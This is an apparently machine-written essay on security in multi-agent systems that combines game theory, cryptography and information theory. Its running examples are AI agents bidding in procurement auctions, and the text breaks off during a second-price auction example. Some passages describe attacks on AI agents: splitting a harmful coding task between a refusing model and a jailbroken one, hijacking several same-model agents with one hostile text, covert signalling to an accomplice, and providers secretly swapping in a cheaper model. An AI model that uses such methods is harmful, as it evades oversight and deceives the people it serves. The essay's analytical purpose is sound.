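# Game-theoretic models of security in multi-agent systems, with cryptography and information theory

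## Games, protocols and measures of information

A multi-agent system is a group of parties, either people or programs, that share a network, market or task while each acts on its own information and pursues its own aims. Analysing its security means working out what a party would gain by breaking the rules, which breaches it could carry out, and what the other parties reveal to observers. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is used to analyse the gains. Cryptography addresses which breaches are feasible by designing procedures whose guarantees hold even when some participants cheat. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures uncertainty and how much a message reduces it. The parties are now often AI agents, which are programs that act for an owner over many steps without asking for approval at each one, and are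 usually built on a language model.

Suppose a town wants to hire a firm to maintain its lifts for a year. Two firms compete, and each sends an AI agent to bid. Each agent holds one private figure, its firm's cost, which is the lowest price the firm could accept without losing money. The lowest bid wins, and the town pays that bid. Neither firm wants its cost to get out, because the rival could use it to undercut the firm and the town could use it to bargain harder next year.

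For this auction, a game theorist asks what price each agent will name, given that it expects the other to be equally calculating. A cryptographer asks whether the town can find the lowest bid without anyone seeing the losing bid, even if a participant cheats. An information theorist asks how much an observer who has seen the price knows about the cost.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

*Cryptography and Game Theory*, a survey by Dodis and Rabin, defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A strategy is the rule, possibly involving a random choice, by which a player picks its action. Payoffs can be very simple. In the bargaining experiments of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), each language model's instructions state its payoff. A seller that trades at price p earns p minus its private cost, and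 a buyer earns its private value minus p. The winner of the lift contract likewise earns price minus cost, and the loser earns nothing.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single player gains by changing only its own. With two players using strategies x₁ and x₂, the condition on player 1 is that u₁(x₁, x₂) ≥ u₁(s, x₂) for every alternative s, where u₁ is player 1's average payoff. The same condition applies to player 2, with the roles swapped. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) explains that finding one can be computationally hard. The definition guarantees only stability, so an equilibrium can be bad for every player.

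In the lift auction each agent knows its own cost but not its rival's. Game theorists call this private information the agent's type. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is an equilibrium in which each player's strategy maps its type to an action. If each agent knows only that its rival's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between $60,000 and $100,000, there is an equilibrium in which each agent bids halfway between its own cost and $100,000. An agent with a cost of $70,000 would bid $85,000. A rival following the same rule bids higher whenever its cost exceeds $70,000, which happens three times in four, so the agent earns ¾ × $15,000 = $11,250 on average, more than it would with any other bid. For example, a bid of $80,000 would always win but earn only $10,000, and a bid of $90,000 would win half the time and also earn $10,000 on average.

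This equilibrium depends on sealed bids, since an agent that could see its rival's bid of $90,000 would offer $89,999. The bids also reveal the costs that the two firms want to hide, because anyone who sees a bid can invert the bidding rule. Doubling a bid of $85,000 and subtracting $100,000 gives the firm's cost of $70,000, even though the agent has played optimally and nobody has broken into its systems.

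Players can sometimes do better with the help of a mediator, a trusted party that collects private inputs and gives each player private advice or an output. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions such that each player, once it has privately heard its own part, gains nothing by disobeying. Dodis and Rabin illustrate it with the game of chicken, in which each of two players either gives way or dares:

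| | Other gives way | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Dare | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row. Without a mediator, there are two equilibria in which one player dares and the other gives way, and a third in which both toss a fair coin and average 2½, because they collide a quarter of the time. Suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes that avoid a collision and tells each player only its own move. A player told to give way knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to dare or to give way. Obeying yields an average of ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2½, and daring would yield ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2½, so the player gains nothing by disobeying. A player told to dare knows that the other will give way, and gets 5, the highest payoff in the game. When both obey, each player averages 3⅓.

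All of this hangs on the advice staying private. A player that heard "give way" and could also read the same advice in the other's message would dare, and take 5 instead of 4. Hence Dodis and Rabin's observation that privacy is the goal in cryptography and only a means in game theory. They add that a mediator can also make things worse: one that mixes collisions in and never lets both players give way can hold them to an average of 2, still in equilibrium. (Cryptographers can often replace a mediator with a protocol among the players themselves.)

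### Commitments, shares and joint computation

A commitment scheme, like a sealed envelope, lets an agent fix a value now, keep it hidden, and reveal it later without being able to change it. An agent might join its bid to a long random string and publish a hash of the two, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. When bidding closes, the agent reveals the bid and the string, and everyone recomputes the hash to check them. Without the random string, a rival could hash every whole-dollar bid between $60,000 and $100,000, only about forty thousand of them, and look for the match.

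Envelopes protect bids only until somebody opens them, though, and in the lift auction an open losing bid reveals the loser's cost. Keeping losing bids secret permanently requires a way to compute with numbers that nobody can see. The usual starting point is secret sharing, which splits a secret so that a set number of shares recover it and fewer reveal nothing. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. Physical locks would require 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, whereas Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial.

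For a two-of-three scheme the polynomial is a straight line, because it takes two points to determine a line. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, so that only remainders after division by 11 count. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. The shares are its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16, or 10, 2 and 5 after taking remainders. Anyone with the first two shares can subtract the first from the second to find the slope (2 − 10 = −8, which leaves remainder 3), then subtract the slope from 10 to recover 7. Someone with only the first share knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but each of the eleven possible secrets has a slope that fits (slope 10 for a secret of 0, slope 9 for a secret of 1, and so on). Because the slope was random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely.

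Holders can also do arithmetic on shares. Suppose a second party shares the secret 2 along the line 2 + 4x, which gives 6, 10 and 3. Each holder adds its two shares, giving 5, 1 and 8. Any two of these sums decode to 9, the sum of the secrets 7 and 2, and no holder sees either secret. Multiplying is harder and requires the holders to exchange messages, but addition and multiplication together can express any computation on finite data, including a comparison of two bids. Many protocols for secure multiparty computation, in which parties compute a joint function while revealing only its output, work this way.

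Dodis and Rabin's own example is an auction, where they see little reason to tell the losers who won or at what price. The function can give each party a different output. In the lift auction, the town would learn the winner and the price, the winning agent would learn that it had won, and the loser would learn only that it had lost.

### The comparison with an ideal trusted party

Cryptographers show that such a protocol reveals nothing more by comparing it with an imaginary ideal model that is secure by construction. They can't do it by ruling out attacks one by one, because the list of possible attacks never ends. In the ideal model, every party privately gives its input to an incorruptible trusted party, who computes the function and returns the outputs. The real model has no trusted party, so the parties exchange messages with one another instead.

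The protocol is secure if, for every adversary that attacks it, there is a second adversary that controls the same parties in the ideal model and produces an indistinguishable result on every set of inputs. The result consists of the honest parties' outputs and everything the adversary reports having learned. Cryptographers call the second adversary a simulator because it must produce a convincing record of the real attack using only the corrupt parties' inputs and outputs. If it can, the attacker learns nothing from the real protocol's messages beyond those inputs and outputs, since it could have written the messages itself. The definition guarantees correct outputs as well as privacy because the comparison includes the honest parties' outputs.

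Under this guarantee, anything that can go wrong with a perfectly trustworthy auctioneer can still go wrong with the protocol. The definition permits a firm to report a false cost or refuse to bid, and whether it does so depends on its incentives. The output may also reveal the input, depending on which function is computed. If the trusted party tells the town that the price is $85,000, the town can work out the $70,000, and no cryptography can prevent this.

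### Entropy, leakage and channel capacity

In that example, the observer either works out the hidden information or does not, but only because the bidding rule is so simple. Usually an observer learns only part of it, and measuring how much requires a unit. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon studied how to reproduce at one point a message chosen at another, and the measures that came from that work apply equally well to messages that someone wants to keep hidden.

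An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information when it happens, so rare events carry more. Entropy is the average of this over all possible values of X, H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), and it measures how uncertain an observer is about X. In a simplified version of the lift auction, a firm's cost is either low or high with equal probability, so the observer's uncertainty is exactly one bit. If the cost were low with probability 0.9, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, because guessing "low" would be right most of the time.

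If both costs are equally likely again and the agent's opening offer matches the true cost nine times in ten, so that an aggressive offer usually means a low cost, the observer is 90% sure of the cost after seeing the offer. The remaining uncertainty is again 0.47 bits. This is the conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), which is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing a related variable Y. The offer has therefore leaked 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

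The same offer can be treated as a communication channel that flips one bit in ten. Channel capacity is the most information, in bits per use, that a channel can carry reliably, and for this channel it is also 0.53. With a good code, a sender could transmit roughly 530 bits to a receiver over a thousand offers with very few errors. The two figures coincide here because the example is symmetric, but leakage measures what an agent gives away unintentionally, while capacity is the upper limit on what it could deliberately pass to an accomplice.

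*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives a numerical example of unintended leakage. An agent is buying health insurance for a client whose limit is $3,000, and a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a claim without exposing the data behind it, keeps that limit from the insurer. The agent then offers $2,600, $2,850 and $2,950. The increases are $250 and $100, and an insurer who guesses that they will keep shrinking in the same proportion would expect the offers to level off at about $3,017. The offers therefore reveal the approximate limit even though the proof keeps it hidden.

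In 3,000 simulated negotiations, Rani's inference programs estimated the hidden limit to within a twentieth of the possible range 82 to 83% of the time. Adding random noise to the offers cut this to between 33 and 40%, but also reduced the share of negotiations that succeeded from 97% to about 90%. Heavy leakage is built into the simulation, because the agent follows a formula that ends exactly at its limit in the last round. The programs behind the lower figures had trained on offers without noise, so the defence looks better than it would against an attacker trained on noisy offers. Even so, the example is convincing as an existence proof.

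### Secrecy against unlimited power and secrecy that rests on hard problems

The single share in Shamir's scheme hides the secret from an attacker with any amount of computing power, because every possible secret is equally consistent with that share. Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) set out the general theory of such secrecy thirty years earlier. A cipher is perfectly secret when seeing the coded message Y leaves an observer's uncertainty about the original message X unchanged, that is, when H(X|Y) = H(X). For example, suppose the agent wants to tell its owner "low" or "high", and the two share the result of a secret coin toss made beforehand. If the coin landed heads, the agent sends the truth, and if it landed tails, the agent sends the opposite. An eavesdropper sees "low" half the time whatever the truth is. This protection requires one fresh secret coin toss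 for every bit sent.

Most cryptography in daily use gives a weaker guarantee, known as computational security. The observed data determine the secret, but extracting it would take more computation than any attacker can perform. Public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key, is a clear example. The encrypted bid and the public key together determine the bid completely, so by Shannon's measure the observer has no uncertainty left. Entropy does not account for the computation needed to work out what the evidence implies, so an analyst who applies it carelessly to encrypted traffic will conclude that the encryption hides nothing.

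Cryptographers usually define security against attackers with limited computing power, whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length. A scheme is secure if every such attacker's advantage over guessing is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the key length. Proofs of security rest on assumptions, such as that factoring large integers is hard. The textbook *Cryptography* states that no known practical system has been proved secure under a stricter definition, which requires that even the best possible attack need some very large number of operations.

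Protocols can tolerate more corrupt parties if they need to be secure only against a computationally limited attacker. Dodis and Rabin summarize the limits for multiparty computation. Against an unlimited attacker, protocols with only private lines between the parties can guarantee everyone the output only if fewer than a third of the parties are corrupt. If the parties can also broadcast reliably and accept a tiny chance of error, the bound rises to a half. Against a computationally limited attacker, results stay correct and inputs private even if all the parties but one are corrupt, though the corrupt parties may then take their output and leave the others without theirs.

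### Two meanings of "game"

In cryptography, a game is a test that defines what it means to break a scheme, which is quite different from a game like the lift auction. In the test for whether a commitment scheme hides its contents, an attacker names two bids, say $85,000 and $90,000. A challenger tosses a coin to choose one and hands over a commitment to it, and the attacker guesses which bid is inside. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the scheme hides its contents if no efficient attacker wins more than negligibly above half. A similar test defines "indistinguishable" in the real and ideal comparison. An efficient program receives a record from one of the two models, and the models are indistinguishable if every such program is almost exactly as likely to answer "real" in both cases.

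In a cryptographic security game, the challenger is part of the definition and has no payoff, and the analysis involves no equilibrium. The security claim covers every efficient attacker, even one with no reason to attack. In a strategic game, payoffs are central, and the prediction applies only to players who pursue them.

The two kinds of analysis can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A cipher that costs a million dollars to break is poor by a cryptographer's standards, but no bidder would spend that to win a contract worth $15,000 in profit. A commitment scheme may pass its test perfectly even though both agents' rational bids reveal their costs as soon as the envelopes are opened. Dodis and Rabin list further differences in convention. Game theorists usually let a deviating player compute without limit but assume that it acts alone, whereas cryptographers usually limit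 the computation and plan for large coalitions. Cryptographers also accept that a party may quit partway through, while in a game quitting is another action whose payoff the modeller has to specify.

### Why interacting AI agents raise the question now

The lift auction is barely hypothetical. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines whether a firm should delegate procurement contracts to language-model agents, and compares their bargaining with a Bayesian equilibrium in which rational parties agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both. In one test item from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent sells a used Honda for an owner who asks for $15,000, will take $12,000, and forbids any mention of a minimum. The buyer first asks for the lowest price the seller would take.

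Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a research agenda they have since revised, that the security of multi-agent systems needs its own field. By their definition, such a system links at least two AI agents, each of which decides for itself and may know things that the others don't. The agents affect one another by exchanging messages or by altering surroundings that they share. Their central claim is that "individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems", so certifying each agent separately does not show that the whole system is safe.

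*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The claim is mathematically sound and nearly trivial. In the proof, one agent holds one capability, another holds a second, and together the two unlock a third, which is forbidden. Shamir's scheme with a threshold of two already has this structure, since one share is harmless and two reveal the secret, and Spera acknowledges that security engineers have known the phenomenon for decades. Its practical importance depends on how often real systems have this structure. Spera found steps that needed several capabilities at once in 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-using runs from public benchmarks. This shows that the structure is common, but it doesn't measure how often harm results.

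In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach the same conclusion using the theory of computation. They define an agent as unsafe if it ever instructs its computer to run a program from a dangerous class. Agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group. If memory and time are unlimited, no algorithm can decide in general whether even a single agent is safe. With finite limits, the question is decidable but intractable in the worst case.

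The agenda cites a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues as evidence from actual models. They split the job of writing vulnerable code between Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker one whose safeguards they had bypassed. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the pair succeeded 43% of the time. The term "individually safe" fits the weaker model only loosely, since it was harmless just for lack of skill. Still, testers who examined each model by itself would have passed both.

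Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose building on commitments and multiparty computation, but they concede that nobody yet knows how to apply these tools to agents that talk freely. A multiparty protocol needs a function that the parties have fixed in advance and messages in a prescribed form, but language-model agents write whatever seems useful at the time. An agent that seals its bid in a secure commitment can still disclose in its next message that its owner cannot go any lower.

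## Deciding who may attack and what they want

Any claim that the lift auction is secure holds only against some class of attackers, so an analyst must first state who might break the rules, what they want, and what they would pay or risk to get it. Underestimating the attackers leaves the auction open to real attacks, while overestimating them can rule out every protocol the town could afford, and sometimes every possible protocol.

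### Attackers who only watch and attackers who do anything

Cryptographers have traditionally chosen between two models of an attacker. A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but studies every message it receives for clues about the others' inputs. The insurer in Rani's example, who could estimate a client's limit from three offers, only needed to be semi-honest. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, regardless of what it gains or loses.

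The earlier secret-sharing example shows why the choice between a semi-honest and a malicious model matters. Three holders had the shares 5, 1 and 8 of a sum, and any two of these shares decode to 9 (modulo 11). If the holders are semi-honest, they announce their shares and everyone learns 9. A malicious first holder can announce 6 instead of 5. Anyone who combines that 6 with the second holder's 1 gets 0, but the liar knows that the lie added 2 to the answer and can still work out the true sum. Checking the third holder's 8 would reveal the lie, because no straight line passes through all three points, but it would not identify the liar. A protocol for semi-honest parties need not include this check, so if one party is malicious, the others can accept a wrong answer.

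The malicious model suits systems in which a single breach is intolerable or the attackers' aims are unknown. Halpern cites unknown aims as the reason the model is popular in distributed computing, where researchers call malicious agents Byzantine. An attacker there may want to delay a decision or make the other agents disagree, and nobody knows what payoffs to attach to such goals. The model's drawback is inefficiency. Aumann and Lindell (2010) wrote in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* that very few truly efficient protocols existed for it. Later protocols are more efficient, but the limits on corrupt parties described earlier still apply.

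### Agents that follow their payoffs

A rational agent deviates from a protocol only if doing so raises its expected payoff. Assuming that attackers are rational makes some otherwise impossible tasks possible. *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary* (Groce, Katz and colleagues, 2012) studies how a group can agree on one decision when some members cheat. In the standard theory, no protocol can tolerate cheating by half the members or more, but the paper shows that this limit no longer holds for attackers with certain natural preferences.

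The weak point of a game-theoretic security model is its list of payoffs, because a rational agent may want the system to fail. In the simplest models, a rational agent only skips steps to save effort. *Building Regular Registers with Rational Malicious Servers and Anonymous Clients* (2017), a paper on shared storage, instead considers servers whose controllers profit when the protocol breaks down.

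In the lift auction, a firm that already holds the contract and keeps it if the auction collapses would fit that description. An analyst who assumed that the loser earns nothing would have missed such a firm.

Outsiders can also change an agent's payoffs. *SoK* (2023), a survey, warns that rational agents stop behaving well when an external party offers them something better. A $20,000 bribe outweighs the $15,000 profit that kept the bidder following the rules, and the original payoff table does not include the bribe.

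### Agents that cheat unless the risk is too high

Many businesses would cheat if nobody would notice, but could not tolerate the embarrassment of being caught. Aumann and Lindell designed covert security for such adversaries. A covert protocol lets some cheating succeed, but guarantees that the honest parties detect an attempt with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor.

Aumann and Lindell's definition requires that if a strategy can cheat successfully with probability q, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × q. This covers all efficient attackers, though a reckless one may accept being caught and cheat anyway. Aumann and Lindell first consider a definition that covers only attackers whose messages look honest. It would not protect against an attacker who accepts exposure in one run in a million, even if that attacker learned everyone's inputs every time.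 Requiring the honest parties to catch every attacker with probability ε also fails, because an attacker who cheats in only 1% of runs gives them nothing to catch in the other 99%.

In their two-party protocol, one party prepares ℓ encrypted copies of the computation. The other picks one at random to use and asks for the keys to the rest, so a single altered copy escapes inspection with probability 1/ℓ. The protocol also splits each input bit into m random pieces to stop a cheating party from learning the bit by sabotaging its delivery. This gives ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)). Three copies and three pieces give ε = ½, and ten of each give about 0.9.

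Detection deters attackers only if they have something to lose. Faust, Hazay and colleagues (2022) note in announcing their paper *Financially Backed Covert Security* that covert security works well among parties with known identities who care about their reputations. An owner who can delete an AI agent and register a new one doesn't have to worry about reputation, so the designer needs a penalty to deter that owner.

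### How large the penalty must be

Suppose an agent would gain $10,000 by cheating undetected, but has a 0.2 chance of being detected, in which case it gains nothing and pays a penalty F. Cheating then yields 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × F on average, which is negative only if F exceeds $40,000. In general, for a gain G and a detection probability p, cheating loses money on average only if the penalty exceeds G(1 − p)/p.

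If an agent keeps its gain even when caught, as a spy keeps the information it has read, it collects $10,000 whether or not it is caught, and the penalty must exceed $50,000. Aumann and Lindell define a version of covert security for each case. In the stronger version, a cheater caught by the honest parties learns nothing about their inputs, while in the weaker version it learns all of them.

A cautious designer who believes the original estimates might set the penalty at $45,000. Small errors are enough to defeat it:

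| True detection probability | True gain | Penalty needed | Average result of cheating with a $45,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $10,000 | $40,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.15 | $10,000 | $56,667 | +$1,750 |
| 0.10 | $10,000 | $90,000 | +$4,500 |
| 0.20 | $12,000 | $48,000 | +$600 |

The conclusion reverses if the detection probability falls below about 0.18 or the gain rises above $11,250. Errors in the detection probability matter more than errors in the gain, because doubling the gain doubles the necessary penalty, but halving the detection probability more than doubles it. A covert protocol helps because its detection probability, ε, comes from a proof rather than an auditor's guess. With ε at 0.9, a penalty of about $1,100 would be enough.

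Estimates of an attacker's gain are furthest off when a single act brings in money repeatedly. In *When One Leak Pays Forever*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) study committees whose members jointly hold a decryption key and could sell it. They prove that the expected penalty must cover the discounted value of every round that a single leak opens. If one key protects twelve monthly auctions, and early access to each is worth $10,000 to a buyer, the expected penalty must reach $120,000 (ignoring discounting). At a detection probability of 0.2, that means a fine of $600,000, compared with $50,000 for a single auction. Changing the key every month brings the required fine back down, provided the committee can't sell anything that also opens later months.

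The penalty can also shrink. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, consider providers who charge for answers from one AI model and may secretly run a cheaper one. Suppose a provider has deposited $5,000, an auditor checks 1% of rounds, and a failed check costs 20% of the remaining deposit. The expected penalty is $10 a round, just enough to deter a provider who would save $10 a round by cheating. After one failed check, the deposit is $4,000 and the expected penalty is $8, so the provider would profit from cheating from then on.

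The extra penalty this requires depends on how long providers expect to stay. If providers value each day's earnings at 95% of the previous day's, the initial expected penalty must be at least 3.8% higher than the one-round test requires. But Shang and colleagues also report that 0.5 to 1.5% of providers leave each day, which implies a figure nearer 99% and raises the necessary margin to about 20%.

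### Coalitions and agents with unknown aims

Real populations contain agents with different motives. Halpern reports that almost 70% of users on the file-sharing network Gnutella shared nothing, as a simple payoff calculation predicts, but others kept sharing despite some disadvantage and legal risk to themselves. The Byzantine–Altruistic–Rational (BAR) model therefore divides agents into malicious, honest and rational ones. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) defines honest agents as those who cannot or will not change the code they were given. *SoK* (2019), a survey of security models for cryptocurrencies, reports that analysts usually assume the worst possible placement and behaviour of the malicious agents when calculating a rational agent's expected payoff.

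A plain Nash equilibrium is inadequate for such a population because it only rules out profitable deviations by one player while everyone else complies. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) illustrates the problem with three pirates and 300 coins. Each pirate cooperates or defects. If exactly two defect, they take 150 coins each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each pirate gets 100. Universal cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone defector still gets 100, but any two pirates can profit by defecting together.

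Halpern's definitions cover both gaps. Here σ denotes the strategies that the protocol prescribes, and u_i(τ_C, σ_−C) is player i's average payoff when the members of a group C switch to τ_C and everyone else complies.

- σ is k-resilient if, for every coalition C of at most k players and every joint deviation τ_C, some member i of C has u_i(τ_C, σ_−C) ≤ u_i(σ). In other words, no such coalition can make all its members better off, even if they talk among themselves while they play.
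- σ is t-immune if, for every group T of at most t players, every τ_T and every player i outside T, u_i(τ_T, σ_−T) ≥ u_i(σ). Whatever the group does, it cannot hurt anyone else.
- σ is a (k,t)-robust equilibrium if it is t-immune and, however any group T of at most t players behaves, the strategies of the remaining players are still k-resilient.

A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1, t = 0. The pirates' cooperation is 1-resilient, and it is also 1-immune because a lone defector harms nobody. But having both properties does not make it (1,1)-robust. If one pirate defects for reasons of its own, a second pirate gains by joining in, and the third ends up with nothing.

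Immunity is hard to achieve. In the lift auction, a malicious agent can bid one dollar and take the contract, which cuts its rival's average profit from $11,250 to zero. The auction's equilibrium is therefore not even 1-immune, and cryptography would not change that, because the rules allow a one-dollar bid. The town would have to change the auction, perhaps by requiring bidders to prove they can do the work at the price they bid.

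Resilience, on the other hand, can be too weak. It does not rule out a deviation in which one member gains $5,000 and another loses $1,000, although the winner could compensate the loser. Lin and colleagues avoid this by treating a coalition as a single player that shares its proceeds. This test is better when one owner runs several agents, because the owner cares only about the total.

### An attacker who buys participants

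Sometimes the participants trust one another and the threat comes from outside. In *Rational Protocol Design*, Garay, Katz and colleagues (2013) model this as a two-move game. A designer publishes a protocol, and an attacker who has read it then chooses which participants to corrupt and what to do with them. The attacker gains γp for breaking privacy and γc for making the output wrong, and loses γ$ for each participant it corrupts. The protocol's score is the attacker's best achievable payoff, which the designer tries to minimize.

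To decide whether an attack has broken anything, Garay and colleagues return to the comparison with an ideal trusted party. They give the simulator two extra powers, to replace the output and to query the function an additional time, and assign a value to each use. The attacker's payoff is the lowest total value among the simulations that succeed. This payoff can rank two protocols that are both insecure by the ordinary definition, and the protocols that hold the attacker to the lowest payoff are exactly those the designer would choose in equilibrium.

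Suppose that five servers run the lift auction, that corrupting each costs $4,000, and that the losing bid is worth $10,000 to an attacker. Garay and colleagues describe a protocol that keeps inputs private as long as most servers are honest, and keeps the output correct however many are corrupt. Corrupting one or two servers therefore gains the attacker nothing. Corrupting three reveals the losing bid but costs $12,000, so the attacker does best not to attack. A cryptographer would call this protocol insecure against three corruptions, but no attacker with these payoffs would make them. If the secret were worth $13,000 and a false result $9,000, however, no protocol could make attacks unprofitable for some functions.

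Even then some protocols are better than others. Suppose one of two parties receives its output first and can then quit, leaving the other to compute an answer with a default value in place of the missing input. The simulator can treat this as either a breach of privacy or a wrong output, and uses whichever is worth less to the attacker. If a breach is worth $10,000, a wrong output is worth $14,000, and corrupting a party costs $3,000, an attacker who knows which party comes first nets $7,000. The protocol of Garay and colleagues picks the order at random after the attacker has chosen whom to corrupt. The attacker then succeeds half the time and nets $2,000 on average. For some functions, no protocol can reduce this further.

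Most of these results need only bounds on the attacker's payoffs, so they are more usable than they first appear. The assumption that each additional participant costs the same to corrupt is more fragile. If all five servers run the same AI model, a text that hijacks one will probably hijack the rest. Corrupting all five then costs little more than corrupting one, and a protocol that relied on a majority costing $12,000 to corrupt loses that protection.

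### Committing to a random schedule

Physical security uses a closely related game, the Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, recommends this model when attackers can observe a defence before they act, and a simultaneous-move game when neither side can see the other's choice. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite the ARMOR system, which Pita and colleagues deployed at Los Angeles International Airport in 2008, as a founding application of Stackelberg security games.

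The defender commits to probabilities and keeps each day's draw secret. In a simple example, one patrol must protect two entrances. An attack on an unguarded entrance is worth 6 to the attacker at the main gate and 3 at the side gate, and an attack on a guarded entrance is worth nothing. If the patrol always stands at the main gate, the attacker can gain 3 at the side gate. If it stands at the main gate two days in three, the attacker expects 6 × ⅓ = 2 there and 3 × ⅔ = 2 at the side gate, so watching for weeks doesn't help the attacker find a better target. The random order in the two-party protocol works the same way.

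As with penalties, the answer depends on accurate payoffs. If the side gate were worth 6 to the attacker, the two-in-three schedule would concede 4, while an even split would concede 3. A defender that can list the kinds of attacker it may face and give each a probability can use a Bayesian version of the game to account for all of them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point to efficient exact algorithms for solving these games.

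### Agents whose payoffs nobody knows

Cryptographic definitions avoid the problem by leaving payoffs out, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining the security of AI systems this way, using two games. In the completeness game, a program that has not seen the trained model chooses a request and some accompanying text, and the system must give an acceptable answer with probability at least p. In the security game, an attacker with specified powers, such as reading the model, tampering with its training data or inserting text into its input, tries to provoke an unacceptable answer. The attacker's advantage is its success rate minus the failure rate allowed in the completeness game, 1 − p. If a system may fail 5% of the time without an attacker and an attacker makes it fail 30% of the time, the advantage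 is 25 percentage points.

The proposal makes it possible to compare attacks and supports some proofs. For example, Villa and colleagues prove that a system that generates answers and a filter that checks them can be combined safely if each is secure for its own part of the definition of "acceptable". However, they state that no program can implement the test of acceptability, whereas the challenger in a commitment game can check a guess immediately. People can judge a sample of answers, but the definition covers every efficient attacker, including those whose attacks nobody has tried.

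Bringing incentives back into the model would be useful for a system of several agents, but rational, covert and bribe-based models all need payoffs, and an AI agent may not have any that an outsider can discover. Its instructions may state a payoff, but training may have given it other tendencies, and hostile text that it reads during a task can redirect it. Experiments would have to measure how closely real models follow their stated payoffs, and the results for one model may not hold for its successor.

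Halpern suggests that malicious players are perhaps better thought of as rational players whose payoffs the others do not know. On that view, an analyst need not discover what an opaque agent wants, and can count it among the t players that the definition of robustness allows to behave arbitrarily. The guarantee then holds whatever the agent's goals are.

This is sound, but penalties and rewards then contribute nothing to the guarantee for agents in that group, and the protocol needs more participants as t grows. The choice of t must also allow for agents misbehaving together, not just for the number expected to misbehave on an average day, because agents built on the same model are likely to share its hidden tendencies. If three of the five auction servers run one model, the analyst should count either all three toward t or none of them. Using models from different developers would allow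 a smaller t, as long as those models do not share a weakness.

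## Choosing a test of stability when cryptography can be broken by luck

After naming the attackers, the analyst chooses a test for whether any of them would gain by deviating. The usual test, Nash equilibrium, fits badly with cryptography. Cryptographers treat an event of negligible probability as impossible, but game theorists multiply its probability by the prize, so a large enough prize can make an attack worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above zero.

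### A guess worth four dollars

Suppose a machine picks a random 128-bit number and publishes a commitment to it. An agent may pay $1 to guess the number, and wins 2^130 dollars if it is right. A guess is right with probability 1/2^128, so it wins 2^130 ÷ 2^128 = $4 on average, and an agent that maximises its average payoff will pay the dollar. But the agent will almost certainly lose. Even if it had played a billion rounds every second since the Big Bang, its chance of ever winning would be about one in 800 billion.

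The commitment adds a further problem, because it lets the agent test candidates before it answers. Suppose the commitment is a hash of the number, which is random enough to need no extra random string to hide it. The agent hashes a candidate, compares the result with the published hash, and tries another if they differ. Each test adds 1/2^128 to its chance of success and therefore $4 to its average payoff, so it always gains by testing more. If the number were in a perfect envelope, more thinking would not improve the guess, and answering at random without any tests would be a best reply. With a real commitment, that strategy is far from a best reply, although nobody watching would ever see the results differ.

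### An auction in which truthful bidding stops being an equilibrium

The same thing can happen in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do, because the bid affects only whether the bidder wins, not the price it pays.

Suppose a town sells an old fire engine in a second-price auction. The agents send the auctioneer commitments to their bids, and the auctioneer publishes the commitments in shuffled order. The agents then open their bids privately to the auctioneer, who tells the winner the price and publicly opens only the commitment to the second-highest bid. The winner can check the price without learning who made that bid.

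Each firm would also profit from knowing which rival values the engine most, because that rival will be its main competitor in later sales. If the shuffle is perfectly random, the position of the opened commitment identifies nobody, and truthful bidding is a Nash equilibrium. A real auctioneer's computer generates the shuffle from a short secret key, so an attacker's chance of undoing it can exceed that of a blind guess by some negligible probability ε. This advantage would not help a losing bidder while everyone bids truthfully, because the opened commitment belongs to the second-highest bidder and the losing bidder wants to identify the highest.

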